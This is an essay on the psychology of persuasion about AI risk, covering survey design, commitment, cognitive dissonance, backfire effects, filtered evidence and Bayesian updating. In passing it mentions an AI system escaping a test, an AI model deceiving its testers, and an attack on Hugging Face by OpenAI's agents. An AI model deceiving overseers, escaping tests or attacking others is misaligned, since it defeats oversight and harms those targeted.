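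Researchers often put the pretest at the start of a survey and the final question at the end, hoping that people will forget their first answer, but this seems to achieve little. When Jordan and colleagues varied the amount of material in between, adding more didn't reduce the bias and may have slightly increased it. Most people finished these surveys in five to ten minutes, though, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a gap of weeks. A researcher who can afford it could ask for people's P(doom) in one survey and send them the essay in a second survey a few weeks later. Some people won't come back, but if she assigns the essay and the placebo only to those who do, the dropouts can't make the two groups differ.

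She can also make the study's purpose harder to guess. Alexander called his invitation *AI Persuasion Experiment*, so his readers knew what he was studying before they began. A survey about the future could ask about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change alongside AI, so that the AI question doesn't stand out. Or the pretest could ask about something related, such as trust in technology companies, so that participants have no earlier P(doom) to defend or adjust. Using a related question makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the related answers correlate with the final ones at 0.5 instead of 0.8, she needs about 290 people per group.

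At a public event, the organisers can't hide the purpose, and there is usually no control group. But they could avoid asking anyone twice by surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it. The difference between the two averages estimates how much the talk changed people's views, without pressure to stay consistent with an earlier answer. This estimate would be noisier than the before-and-after comparison at Harvard, and politeness could still inflate it.

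Measuring actions as well as stated views can help researchers distinguish persuasion from politeness. After the essay, participants might divide a small bonus between themselves and a charity, or choose whether to subscribe to a newsletter about AI risk. Someone who would say 7 instead of 6 to be nice may hesitate to give up a pound. People can also donate to please a researcher, so the choice should be private, and ideally offered weeks later by an organisation with no visible link to the study. If P(doom) and donations both rise, politeness becomes a less likely explanation, but a rise in P(doom) alone doesn't show that the higher number was insincere, because stated beliefs predict actions poorly.

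## Why do people stick to a view they have stated?

In experiments by Jordan and colleagues, asking people for their view before they received a message reduced the message's effect by about a fifth. The participants were anonymous and had given their first answer only minutes earlier. Ruth, the minister's adviser, might have told a room full of colleagues that an AI catastrophe is science fiction, and she would then have more to lose by changing her answer. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why she might stick to it, and later tests support some much better than others. The main experiments covered topics such as line lengths, tuition fees and the death penalty, so we can only infer what they imply for conversations about AI risk.

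### Commitment

People may defend a view simply because they have put it on record. The classic experiment on this dates from 1955. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had 101 students judge which of three lines was as long as a given line. Each student also learned what three other people had supposedly answered. The experimenters controlled those answers and made them unanimous and wrong on 24 of the 36 judgments. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, and some of them wrote down their own answer before they saw the others':

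| What students did before they saw the others' answers | Average number of times they gave the others' wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.9 |
| Wrote on a pad that they erased after each judgment | 3.9 |
| Wrote on unsigned paper that they later threw away | 1.4 |
| Wrote on signed paper that they handed in | 1.4 |

Writing an answer on an erasable pad, where nobody would ever see it, reduced conformity by about a third. Writing it on paper that wasn't erased reduced conformity much more, and signing the paper made no further difference. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote on unsigned paper felt that someone could still see their answers. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, and the effect of the erasable pad barely reached statistical significance, so the evidence that a purely private commitment makes people stick to an answer is weak.

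The students could rely only on their own eyes and other people's answers. Their first answers were usually right, so commitment helped them resist a mistaken group. Because nobody gave them an argument, the experiment doesn't show that commitment would make Ruth resist a good one. Commitment might equally help someone who has written down that she is worried about AI to keep that view when her colleagues laugh at it.

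People who give in once may also find it easier to give in again. Students who started with the harder task, judging the lines from memory, made 5.7 errors over the whole experiment, compared with 4.1 for those who started with the lines in front of them. An advocate might hope that if Ruth concedes a small point, she will concede larger ones later.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini made this idea well known among fundraisers and salespeople. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007), he explains that people who do something small for a cause come to see themselves as its supporters. A campaigner can therefore make a small request before a larger one, a method called the foot-in-the-door technique. Isenberg and Brauer note in *Commitment consistency* (2022) that almost any relevant action can be the first step, including signing a petition, reading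 an article or completing a survey. A survey about AI risk could therefore commit people to a view as well as measure it.

In *Social Influence*, a review of research on compliance and conformity, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) report that public commitments tend to last longer than private ones, and that active choices matter more than passive ones. In one experiment they describe, people decided whether to volunteer for an AIDS awareness project. Weeks later, those who had indicated their decision actively on a form held more extreme positions than those who had indicated it passively. People who had actively agreed to volunteer were also more likely to turn up than those who had agreed passively.

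If an advocate opens a meeting by asking Ruth for her P(doom) in front of her colleagues, she may feel she has to defend her answer for the rest of the hour. He can skip the question if he doesn't need the number, or ask her privately and in writing if he wants to measure whether he persuaded her. If she already agrees with him, a public statement could help by making her view last, but he won't know whether she agrees until he has asked her in private.

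### Some people care less about consistency

Cialdini and colleagues developed a questionnaire in 1995 to measure how much people value being consistent. Only people with high scores behaved as theories of consistency predict. In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (2001), Guadagno, Asher and colleagues found the opposite effect among people with low scores, who were less likely to agree to the next request when reminded that they had helped before.

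An average over both kinds of people can hide the effect of commitment. The effect also varies by culture. Cialdini and Goldstein describe a comparison in which consistency with earlier decisions influenced Americans more than Poles, largely because the Americans were more individualistic. Most of the research comes from North America, so advocates have reason to be careful about applying it elsewhere.

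People are especially likely to resist a second request when the same person makes it right after the first. If Ruth agrees to read a report on AI risk, the advocate may do better to wait before asking her to brief the minister, or to let a colleague ask.

### Cognitive dissonance

In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they often reduce it by changing one of the thoughts. He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. Someone who says something he doesn't believe can reduce the discomfort by coming to believe it, since he can't take back what he said.

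Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the amount of dissonance as a function of

D/(D + C),

where D is the sum of the conflicts between what a person said and everything else he knows, and C is the sum of whatever fits with having said it. A large payment adds to C, because it gives the person a good reason for having said something he didn't believe. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore made a surprising prediction, that people who get less money for saying something false will come to believe it more.

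They had male students at Stanford spend an hour on two dull tasks, filling a tray with spools and turning pegs. They then offered some students $1 or $20 to tell a young woman waiting to do the same tasks that the tasks were a lot of fun. Afterwards an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those who had received $20, and +1.35 among those who had received $1.

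The result became famous, but each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also report discarding the answers of 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were boring. Students who wouldn't lie for a dollar probably wouldn't have convinced themselves that they enjoyed the tasks either, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the result. The psychologist John Rijsman recalls that he worked on a replication in the 1960s that failed, and that others in the field did not take the problem very seriously.

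Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. They had people write an essay against their own view, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply telling others to write it. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so on most versions of the theory they should feel more dissonance and change their view more. In a 1983 study with ten people in each group, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found that those reminded they could refuse changed their view much more than those told to write.

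*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 people recruited. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees, which nearly all the students opposed. On a nine-point scale of support, students who felt free to refuse averaged 2.60 afterwards, and those simply told to write averaged 2.66. The results rule out all but a tiny effect of choice in this experiment. A third group, who wrote about other policies the university should look at, averaged only 2.14.

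Some critics replied that the students who received the instruction still felt fairly free to decline, rating their freedom at 4.4 out of 9 on average, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the replication team, answers that participants in the same condition of nine earlier experiments reported feeling even freer, and that the researchers still counted those results as support for the theory. The paper doesn't claim to have disproved the theory. It also lists about 100 earlier experiments of this type. Only three had more than 50 people per condition, and any effect detected in an experiment smaller than that will look large.

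Writing the essay changed people's views whether or not they felt free to refuse. It raised support for higher fees by about half a point compared with writing about something else. Dissonance might explain this, since students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted. But if they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort, the students who felt worst should have ended up more favourable to higher fees than the others, and they ended up less favourable. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that students persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

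An advocate could use self-persuasion without relying on any theory of dissonance. He could ask Ruth to write down the best reasons she can think of to worry about AI, instead of giving her a list. A researcher could test this method by randomly assigning sceptics to write arguments that AI is dangerous, read someone else's arguments, or write about another subject. Self-persuasion could also work against the advocate. A press officer who spends his days writing that fears about AI are overblown may come to believe it, even if he didn't when he took the job.

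Festinger's other well-known evidence is also in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he and two colleagues described a small group that expected a flood to destroy the world and supposedly tried harder to win converts when none came. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the leader had recanted and the group had soon broken up. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses new archival work on the book and studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. This case is a poor basis for predicting that people on either side of the AI debate will hold on to a forecast after events refute it.

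### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can also keep a belief after they learn that the evidence for it was false, even if they never announced the belief to anyone. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In experiments published in 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They gave each student a score of 24, 17 or 10 out of 25, then revealed that they had made the scores up. Students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did.

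One explanation is that students had already thought of reasons for their score. A student with a low score might have decided that she was a poor judge of people, and remembered times when she had misjudged someone. She would still have those memories after the experimenters withdrew the score.

The students also had some reason to doubt experimenters who had just admitted lying to them. Daniel Wegner and colleagues addressed this in 1985 by telling some people beforehand that the score would be false, and the score still influenced them. But most of the effect went away when Ross, Lepper and Hubbard explained to students how a false score could keep influencing them.

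Suppose Ruth dismissed AI risk years ago because she read that a well-known warning rested on a faulty experiment. If she now learns that the experiment was sound, she may still dismiss the risk, because she has since collected other reasons. An advocate could ask about those reasons as well as correct the original mistake. Similarly, someone frightened by a vivid story about an AI system may stay frightened after the story turns out to be wrong, so advocates can't count on a later correction to undo the effect of a doubtful example.

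### Judging evidence by its conclusion

Ruth may also examine an argument more harshly when she dislikes its conclusion. In 1979, Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students two studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. One found that it does and the other that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better and more convincing, and both said their views had become stronger. Judging evidence in this way is called biased assimilation.

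The finding that people rate evidence more favourably when it supports their view has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart. The second finding relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues directly compared people's views before and after they saw the evidence, and found little sign of polarisation. This fits the surveys by Jordan and colleagues, in which people were often wrong about whether their answers had moved and in which direction. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no general tendency for people to move away from evidence they disliked.

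Distrusting a surprising study can also be reasonable, as the next section explains. In practice, though, the same event can seem to support both sides. When an AI system escapes a test and engineers stop it, one reader may take this as proof that such systems are dangerous and another as proof that people can control them.

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy by asking some people to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced the bias, while asking people to be fair and objective did not. Before Ruth reads a report, an advocate could ask her whether she would have thought the researchers' method was good enough if they had found the system harmless. He should ask himself the same thing about reports he likes.

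### Not moving and moving the other way

If Ruth says 10% both before and after an argument, it has failed to move her, though an advocate may fear that he has made things worse. If her answer falls to 5%, the argument may have backfired, meaning that it pushed her away from its conclusion, or her answer may have fallen because she read something reassuring that morning.

For the same reason, the argument did not necessarily backfire with the 15% of participants who lowered their P(doom) in the main round of the AI Impacts polls. Showing that it did would require a comparison with similar people who didn't read the argument.

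In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections can backfire. They gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and randomly added a correction to some of them. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion were more likely to believe that it did than conservatives who read no correction. The finding spread widely, and many people concluded that giving facts to opponents is useless or worse. But the effect did not appear for every claim they corrected, and when Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq claim again with different wording, it did not reappear for conservatives as a whole.

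In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published five experiments that tested corrections on more than 10,000 people, covering 52 political issues where one might expect a backfire. None of the corrections backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. A 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that backfire effects are not a robust finding and recommended more reliable measures. Nyhan himself has since argued that backfire is rare, and that false beliefs usually last because the effects of corrections fade or the corrections never reach people.

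People can accept a fact without accepting the conclusion an advocate draws from it. When Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood tested corrections of Donald Trump's claims, his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. Ruth might likewise accept that an AI model deceived its testers and still think extinction is far-fetched. If the advocate measures only her P(doom), he will miss the part of the argument she accepted.

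In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock reanalysed many survey experiments and found that people who disagree strongly with each other tend to respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. If worried readers go from 40% to 45% and sceptical readers from 5% to 10%, both groups have moved five points but the gap between them is unchanged. An observer who looks only at the gap, or only at whether the sceptics now agree, will miss this movement.

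For most audiences, then, fear of a backfire is a poor reason to stay silent about AI risk. A particular message can still lower people's estimates, as the text about expert opinion may have done in the AI Impacts polls. Coppock's experiments mainly tested ordinary citizens' views on public policy. At the Harvard event, newcomers raised their estimates and self-described experts did not, so listeners may be less likely to move in parallel when some of them have already heard the arguments many times.

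### Defending a view one never stated

People often don't notice when someone changes their stated views for them, which suggests that they aren't firmly attached to those views. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with a list of moral statements, some of them about current political disputes. The survey form was rigged so that when people turned back to the first page, two of the statements had been replaced by their opposites. Someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its reverse.

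The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness. In later experiments on political questions, Strandberg and colleagues found that people's views moved towards the altered answers, and that the change was still detectable a week later.

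These results limit the claim that a stated view is hard to change. People defended what they thought they had said. Like Jordan and colleagues' surveys, this suggests that much of the pull towards consistency depends on memory. Someone who once ticked "unlikely" in a survey on AI may have forgotten that answer a year later and feel no need to stick to it.

Choice blindness probably matters less for people who have thought about a subject for years or whose views others can look up. It also doesn't justify tricking anyone, but an honest advocate can avoid reminding Ruth of what she said last time. Saying "You told me in March that this was nonsense" invites her to defend a position she may have forgotten, so the advocate could ask what she makes of a new report instead.

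### When changing one's mind is public

Journalists and opponents will remind a well-known scientist of what he has said about AI risk. If he reverses himself, he may lose standing and his allies may feel betrayed. His employer may also have money at stake. Suppose an argument raises his private estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%. If he sees little to gain and much to lose by saying so, he will probably repeat his old view. A researcher who studies only his public statements will then record no effect, even though the argument changed his belief.

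People who say the risk is high face the same losses if they change their view. A campaigner who has built a career on warning of extinction could lose donors, friends and a job if she announced that the danger was small. A steady public P(doom), whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence that the person's private estimate is also steady.

Laboratory research supports parts of this account. Cialdini and Goldstein report that people who expect to justify a decision to an audience usually move towards the audience's view if they know it. But in an experiment by Andrew Quinn and Barry Schlenker, people who had to explain their decision and had been led to care about accuracy resisted an audience that preferred a flawed decision. So Ruth may find it easier to change her advice if the minister asked her to find out whether the risk is real than if he asked her to defend the government's position.

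People may also persist with a decision because they were responsible for it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had business students play executives who divide research money between parts of a company. Students gave more money to a failing division when they had made the earlier choice to fund it than when someone else had. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for his findings on responsibility. By analogy, it may be harder to persuade an official who approved a country's AI strategy that it was a mistake than to persuade her successor.

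An advocate can try to make it easier for a scientist to reverse a stated view. He can talk to the scientist in private and promise not to quote him. He can point to new evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so that the scientist can say the facts have changed rather than that he was a fool. If several scientists are having doubts, they can publish a joint statement so that nobody has to go first. These methods are plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested them on AI risk.

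He can also make use of consistency by asking the scientist in advance what would change his mind. If the scientist writes that he would raise his estimate after a certain result, and that result arrives, he has to raise it to be consistent. Writing the prediction down matters because people misremember their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often remembered giving higher probabilities to events that later happened than they really had. Without a written record, someone can easily believe that every new result confirms his prediction.

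Researchers could test whether people are less willing to change their view in public by randomising whether their answers will be published under their names. They would recruit people who have already taken a public position on AI risk, give each of them either an argument or a placebo, and tell a random half that their final answer will appear under their name. If the argument shifts signed answers less than anonymous ones, publicity is making people less willing to report a change of view.

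The difficulty would be finding enough participants. Even a simple comparison between 25 people who sign and 25 who don't could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more on a 10-point scale, and few arguments have had effects nearly that large. Academics, local councillors and company managers are less famous than the scientists whom advocates most want to convince, but there are enough of them for a proper test.

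## When is it reasonable not to be moved by an argument?

Ruth may keep her estimate at 5% because she once told her colleagues that AI risk was science fiction. She may also keep it because the argument gives her little reason to change, even if she can't find a flaw in it. The advocate can't tell which reason applies from her answer alone, so he may blame her psychology when she has judged his evidence soundly.

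### How far an argument should move a listener

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. If Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, her odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose researchers then get a test result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This triples her odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

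An advocate's argument is weaker evidence if Ruth can't check its steps, because she then knows only that a skilled person who wanted to convince her made a convincing case. Clever people can argue well for many false things. Suppose the advocate had a 0.9 probability of making a convincing case if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so her estimate should rise from 5% to only about 5.6%.

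Testing messages can shrink the ratio in the same way. Suppose any one essay has a 30% chance of convincing people like Ruth if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the advocate wrote only one essay and it is convincing, the ratio is 3 and she should move to 14%. But suppose he wrote 20, tested them all and sent her the best. If the essays succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is convincing is 99.9% if the claim is true and 88% if it is false. The ratio is then 1.14, and she should move to about 5.6%, even if the essay she receives is the same.

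### Filtered evidence

The winning argument in such a test is filtered evidence, which means that someone selected it because it favours a particular conclusion. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer treats each fact as if she had found it by chance, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make her believe anything.

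*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also gives a simpler example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how he chose which flips to report:

| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
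| He picked three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| He names three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| He names every head | 6% |

Economists study similar problems as persuasion games, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence their choices. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews these games. In the simplest case, buyers know that every seller has a test report on his furnace. The seller of the best furnace shows his report. Buyers conclude that a silent seller doesn't have the best one, so the seller of the second-best gains by showing his report too, and so on until only the seller of the worst stays silent. But if some sellers have no report, a seller with a bad report can stay silent and pass for one of them.

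Ruth usually faces that harder case. An advocate who doesn't mention the best objection to his argument may be hiding it, or he may never have heard it. She can ask him what the best objection is.

A buyer can also learn from when the arguer stops. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky describes a buyer who starts at 50%. Her estimate should rise with each point the arguer makes, because he evidently hasn't run out, and drop sharply when he concludes, because that suggests he has no more points to make. Another commenter added that a run of bad arguments should lower her estimate even before he stops, since people seldom save their best points for last. But if a phone call cuts the meeting short, she shouldn't lower her estimate because of the points he didn't get to make.

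A weak argument for a claim can be evidence against it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a page on Gwern.net, offers this as a rational explanation of the backfire effect. Suppose Ruth thinks a well-informed advocate would have a strong case with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't. Hearing a strong case should raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to 8.4%. A weak case has probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, so hearing one should halve her odds and lower her estimate from 5% to 2.6%. Some of the people who lowered their P(doom) in the AI Impacts polls may have reasoned like this, but this reasoning makes sense only if they thought the short text they read was the best case available.

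Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because the speaker may have picked the evidence. Someone who knows a debate well has probably already heard the other side's best points and has no reason to assume that a one-sided speaker is hiding anything new, so the speaker's facts still count. A newcomer who has heard only one side should be more careful. Hearing a second speaker with the opposite aim helps, because each has a motive to supply what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks hearing both works almost as well as having one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but less well when a problem has many sides, as AI risk does.

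### Arguments the listener can't check

Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) goes further and defends people who refuse to be argued into strange-sounding beliefs. When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and thought it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, and the replies to the rebuttals, and each seemed just as obviously correct. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were also convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to be wrong. In this field, then, finding an argument convincing gave him no evidence that it was true (a likelihood ratio of 1), and he decided to believe the archaeology professors.

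Ruth has a similar reason for caution if she can't tell a good argument about machine learning from a bad one. Alexander could rely on archaeologists' agreement that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. If she defers to them as a group, she has no good reason to be sure of either extreme. So although she may be justified in ignoring an argument she can't judge, she isn't justified in treating the risk as zero.

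### Accepting a step but not the conclusion

Even an argument that Ruth can check, and accepts, may barely change her conclusion. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, in which someone who meets a surprising fact can adjust any of several connected beliefs to make room for it. Suppose Ruth's 5% comes from multiplying three steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

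| | AI far more capable than people arrives this century | Its goals conflict with ours | People can't switch it off in time | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| After she accepts that AI will arrive sooner | 80% | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| After she also changes her view of its goals | 80% | 25% | 25% | 5% |

The advocate has shifted her estimate about timelines by 30 points, but this alone raises her P(doom) by only three points. She then thinks that an AI built soon will probably resemble today's chatbots, which seem to her like tools with no goals of their own. Her P(doom) returns to 5%, and a survey that measures only P(doom) will record no effect.

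Her second thought could be an excuse or a real consequence of what she has just learned. The advocate could better judge which it was if he had asked her beforehand whether an early AI would be less likely to have dangerous goals. If the three steps together imply a catastrophe, she can't consistently give the combination of all three a higher probability than the catastrophe. If she has, she can restore consistency by raising her estimate of catastrophe or by lowering her confidence in any one of the steps, and logic alone doesn't determine which she should do.

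An argument's effect also depends on which step the listener doubts. If someone gives only a 1% chance that an AI's goals would conflict with ours, a perfect argument about the off switch raises their overall estimate from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Field's survey suggests that experts differ too, with some doubting that AIs will have goals and others confident that people can always turn them off. An advocate can save time by first asking which step the listener finds least likely.

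Advocates can fairly object that such a list may understate the danger. It leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI as a weapon. Listeners may also forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. They may then give a low probability that the off switch fails because they are picturing a much weaker AI than the one in the first step.

### Motivated reasoning or sound distrust?

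Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. Students who rated studies of the death penalty more highly when the results matched their views seem to be a clear example, but people with no such wish could give the same ratings. Suppose half of all studies of AI risk are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. Ruth, who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, reads a study that finds it is. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance that the study is good at 22%, compared with 63% if it had found AI safe. For a colleague who starts at 95%, the two figures should be swapped.

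Ruth thinks the study is probably bad, but reading it should still raise her estimate from 5% to 11%. So a person can judge a study harshly and still learn from it.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experiments often can't isolate the effect of a motive. In one, researchers describe the same methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, but as the calculation shows, the conclusion also affects how reliable the methods seem. In the other, they attribute the same information to the reader's own party or to the opposing one, which also changes how much the reader trusts the source. A difference in responses could come from the motive or from these other changes.

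*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves that for any person whose wishes distort their beliefs, there is an imaginary person without such wishes who starts from different priors and ends up with exactly the same beliefs after any evidence. Researchers therefore can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how worried people and sceptics respond to the same essay. Sceptics also can't prove they are free of motivated reasoning by showing that their responses fit Bayes' rule.

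An advocate needs to know whether people reject a message because they distrust its source or because they want to keep their view, since the two causes need different remedies. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) discusses an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change moved every group except Republicans who knew a lot about politics or science. These Republicans may have wanted to keep their view, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists. A source they find credible could persuade them if the problem is distrust, but may not help if they want to keep their view. Similarly, Ruth might listen to an academic after ignoring the head of an AI company, but not if she is avoiding a conclusion that would lose her the minister's favour.

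### Experiments that could tell them apart

One approach is to give people evidence that has a correct response. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler had people answer a factual question with a guess they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message, from a source that might be unreliable, that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. Since they thought both equally likely, the content of the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust the source. People still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted, according to Little and Nunnari's *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025).

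A researcher could do this with a question such as what share of AI researchers think extinction is at least 10% likely, but not with P(doom) itself, because nobody knows the right answer to that.

Little and Nunnari developed a test that works with ordinary arguments. In logarithms, Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(ratio for evidence 1) + log(ratio for evidence 2).

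The total is the same in either order, so people who learn which conclusion they would prefer and then read the evidence should end up with the same belief as people who read the evidence first. If they don't, the preference may have affected how they read the evidence.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans in the United States considered real ballot propositions. They read a reason for or against each one, and saw examples of politicians from one party who supported it and politicians from the other who opposed it. An endorsement by their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a reason in favour, but it made no more difference when they saw it before the reason than when they saw it after. Little and Nunnari therefore found no evidence that loyalty distorted how participants read the reasons, even though the larger influence of endorsements looks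 like blind loyalty.

In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned it beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If they are right, the minister should let Ruth read the evidence on AI before telling her which policy she will have to defend.

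An order effect can occur without any motive, because people may remember the first and last things they read better than the middle. Changing the order also wouldn't reveal whether Ruth's wishes had shaped her prior before the study began.

Another experiment could test whether people discount filtered evidence. A researcher would tell half the participants that a campaign had chosen an essay on AI risk as the most persuasive of 20, and the other half that the campaign had drawn it from the 20 at random. She could avoid deceiving anyone by actually selecting essays both ways and comparing participants who got the same essay. Participants who correctly discount filtered evidence should change their views less when they believe the campaign chose the most persuasive essay, while those who simply dislike the conclusion should resist about equally in both cases.

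### The case against staying put

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, two rational people can't knowingly disagree. His agreement theorem assumes that they start with the same priors, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current estimates, which means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

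Another person's estimate is itself evidence. Suppose Ruth and the advocate both started at 5%. The advocate saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which took him to 50%, while Ruth saw reassuring evidence with a ratio of ½, which took her to 2.6%. If he tells her his estimate, she can work out that his evidence had a ratio of 19 without hearing what it was, and he can do the same with hers. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both should arrive at odds of 1/19 × 19 × ½ = ½, or a probability of 33%.

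Real people rarely meet these conditions. Ruth and the advocate may have different priors about a technology with no precedent, and she can't be sure that he is giving his honest estimate, so the theorem doesn't show that she should meet him at 33%. But if she has no reason to think she is better informed or more careful than he is, she should give his 50% some weight even when she can't follow his argument. He should give her low estimate some weight too.

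Distrusting every argument also leaves a person unable to learn from good ones. If Ruth assumes that people can argue equally well for true and false claims, her likelihood ratio is 1 for every argument, so no argument can correct her when she is wrong. Alexander acknowledges this problem, and distrusts his own reason mainly when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false, even though they also accept more bad ideas.

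Ruth can use Bayes' rule to check her own reasoning. Before the advocate speaks, her current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the earlier example, she expected a strong case with probability 0.415, which would raise her estimate to 8.4%, and a weak one with probability 0.585, which would lower it to 2.6%. The weighted average is 5%, her current estimate. If a weak case would lower her estimate, a strong one must raise it. A listener who takes weak arguments as reassurance and dismisses strong ones as clever rhetoric is breaking the rule. So is one who discounts warnings from campaigners but accepts reassurance from companies that sell AI, unless she has grounds to think the companies are more reliable.

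### What a single argument can do

An advocate should expect one argument for a technical claim to move careful strangers only slightly if they can't check it. Studies need to be large enough to detect such small changes. If stated P(doom) has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study needs about 85 people per group to detect a move from 5% to 14%, but about 17,400 per group to detect a move from 5% to 5.6%.

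A larger change in belief isn't always a better result. Someone whose estimate goes from 5% to 50% after one essay may change their mind back after reading the first rebuttal, as Alexander did with Velikovsky.

The advocate can give Ruth a better reason to change her mind by offering a test that a false claim is less likely to pass. He could ask her to choose a specialist she trusts to check one step of the argument for errors. Suppose the specialist would approve the step with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Approval would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise her probability for the claim from 5% to 14%. He is unlikely to get her to 14% by talking for an hour, but he might well persuade her to send the argument to the specialist.

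## Do AI researchers and forecasters change their minds?

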